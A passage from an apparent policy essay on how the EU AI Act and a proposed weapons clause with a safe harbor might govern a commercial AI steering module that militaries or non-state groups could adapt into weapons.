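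The EU's AI Act covers the module while the company sells it to film crews, because its purpose is not exclusively military. Once an army adapts it and uses it only for attacks, the Act's military exclusion removes that use from its scope.

Article 25 of the same Act offers a better model. Anyone who changes an AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. A weapons clause could likewise treat whoever fits the module to a weapon as the developer of that weapon. The module's original maker would keep its safe harbor unless it designed or advertised the module for weapons, or knew that a buyer wanted it for one.

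A seller's knowledge will be hard to prove, so the clause should list warning signs that ought to prompt questions, such as an order for 5,000 modules from a warhead manufacturer. The maker might also add a software lock that stops the module from steering into anything. But Aguirre would have regulators assume that people will strip removable safeguards from widely available models, and under that assumption the lock would earn the company little credit. The UN General Assembly's resolution lists the spread of these weapons to non-state actors among its concerns. A non-state group that buys twenty modules from a hobby shop will never apply for a safe harbor, and the shop will have no reason to think the order unusual.
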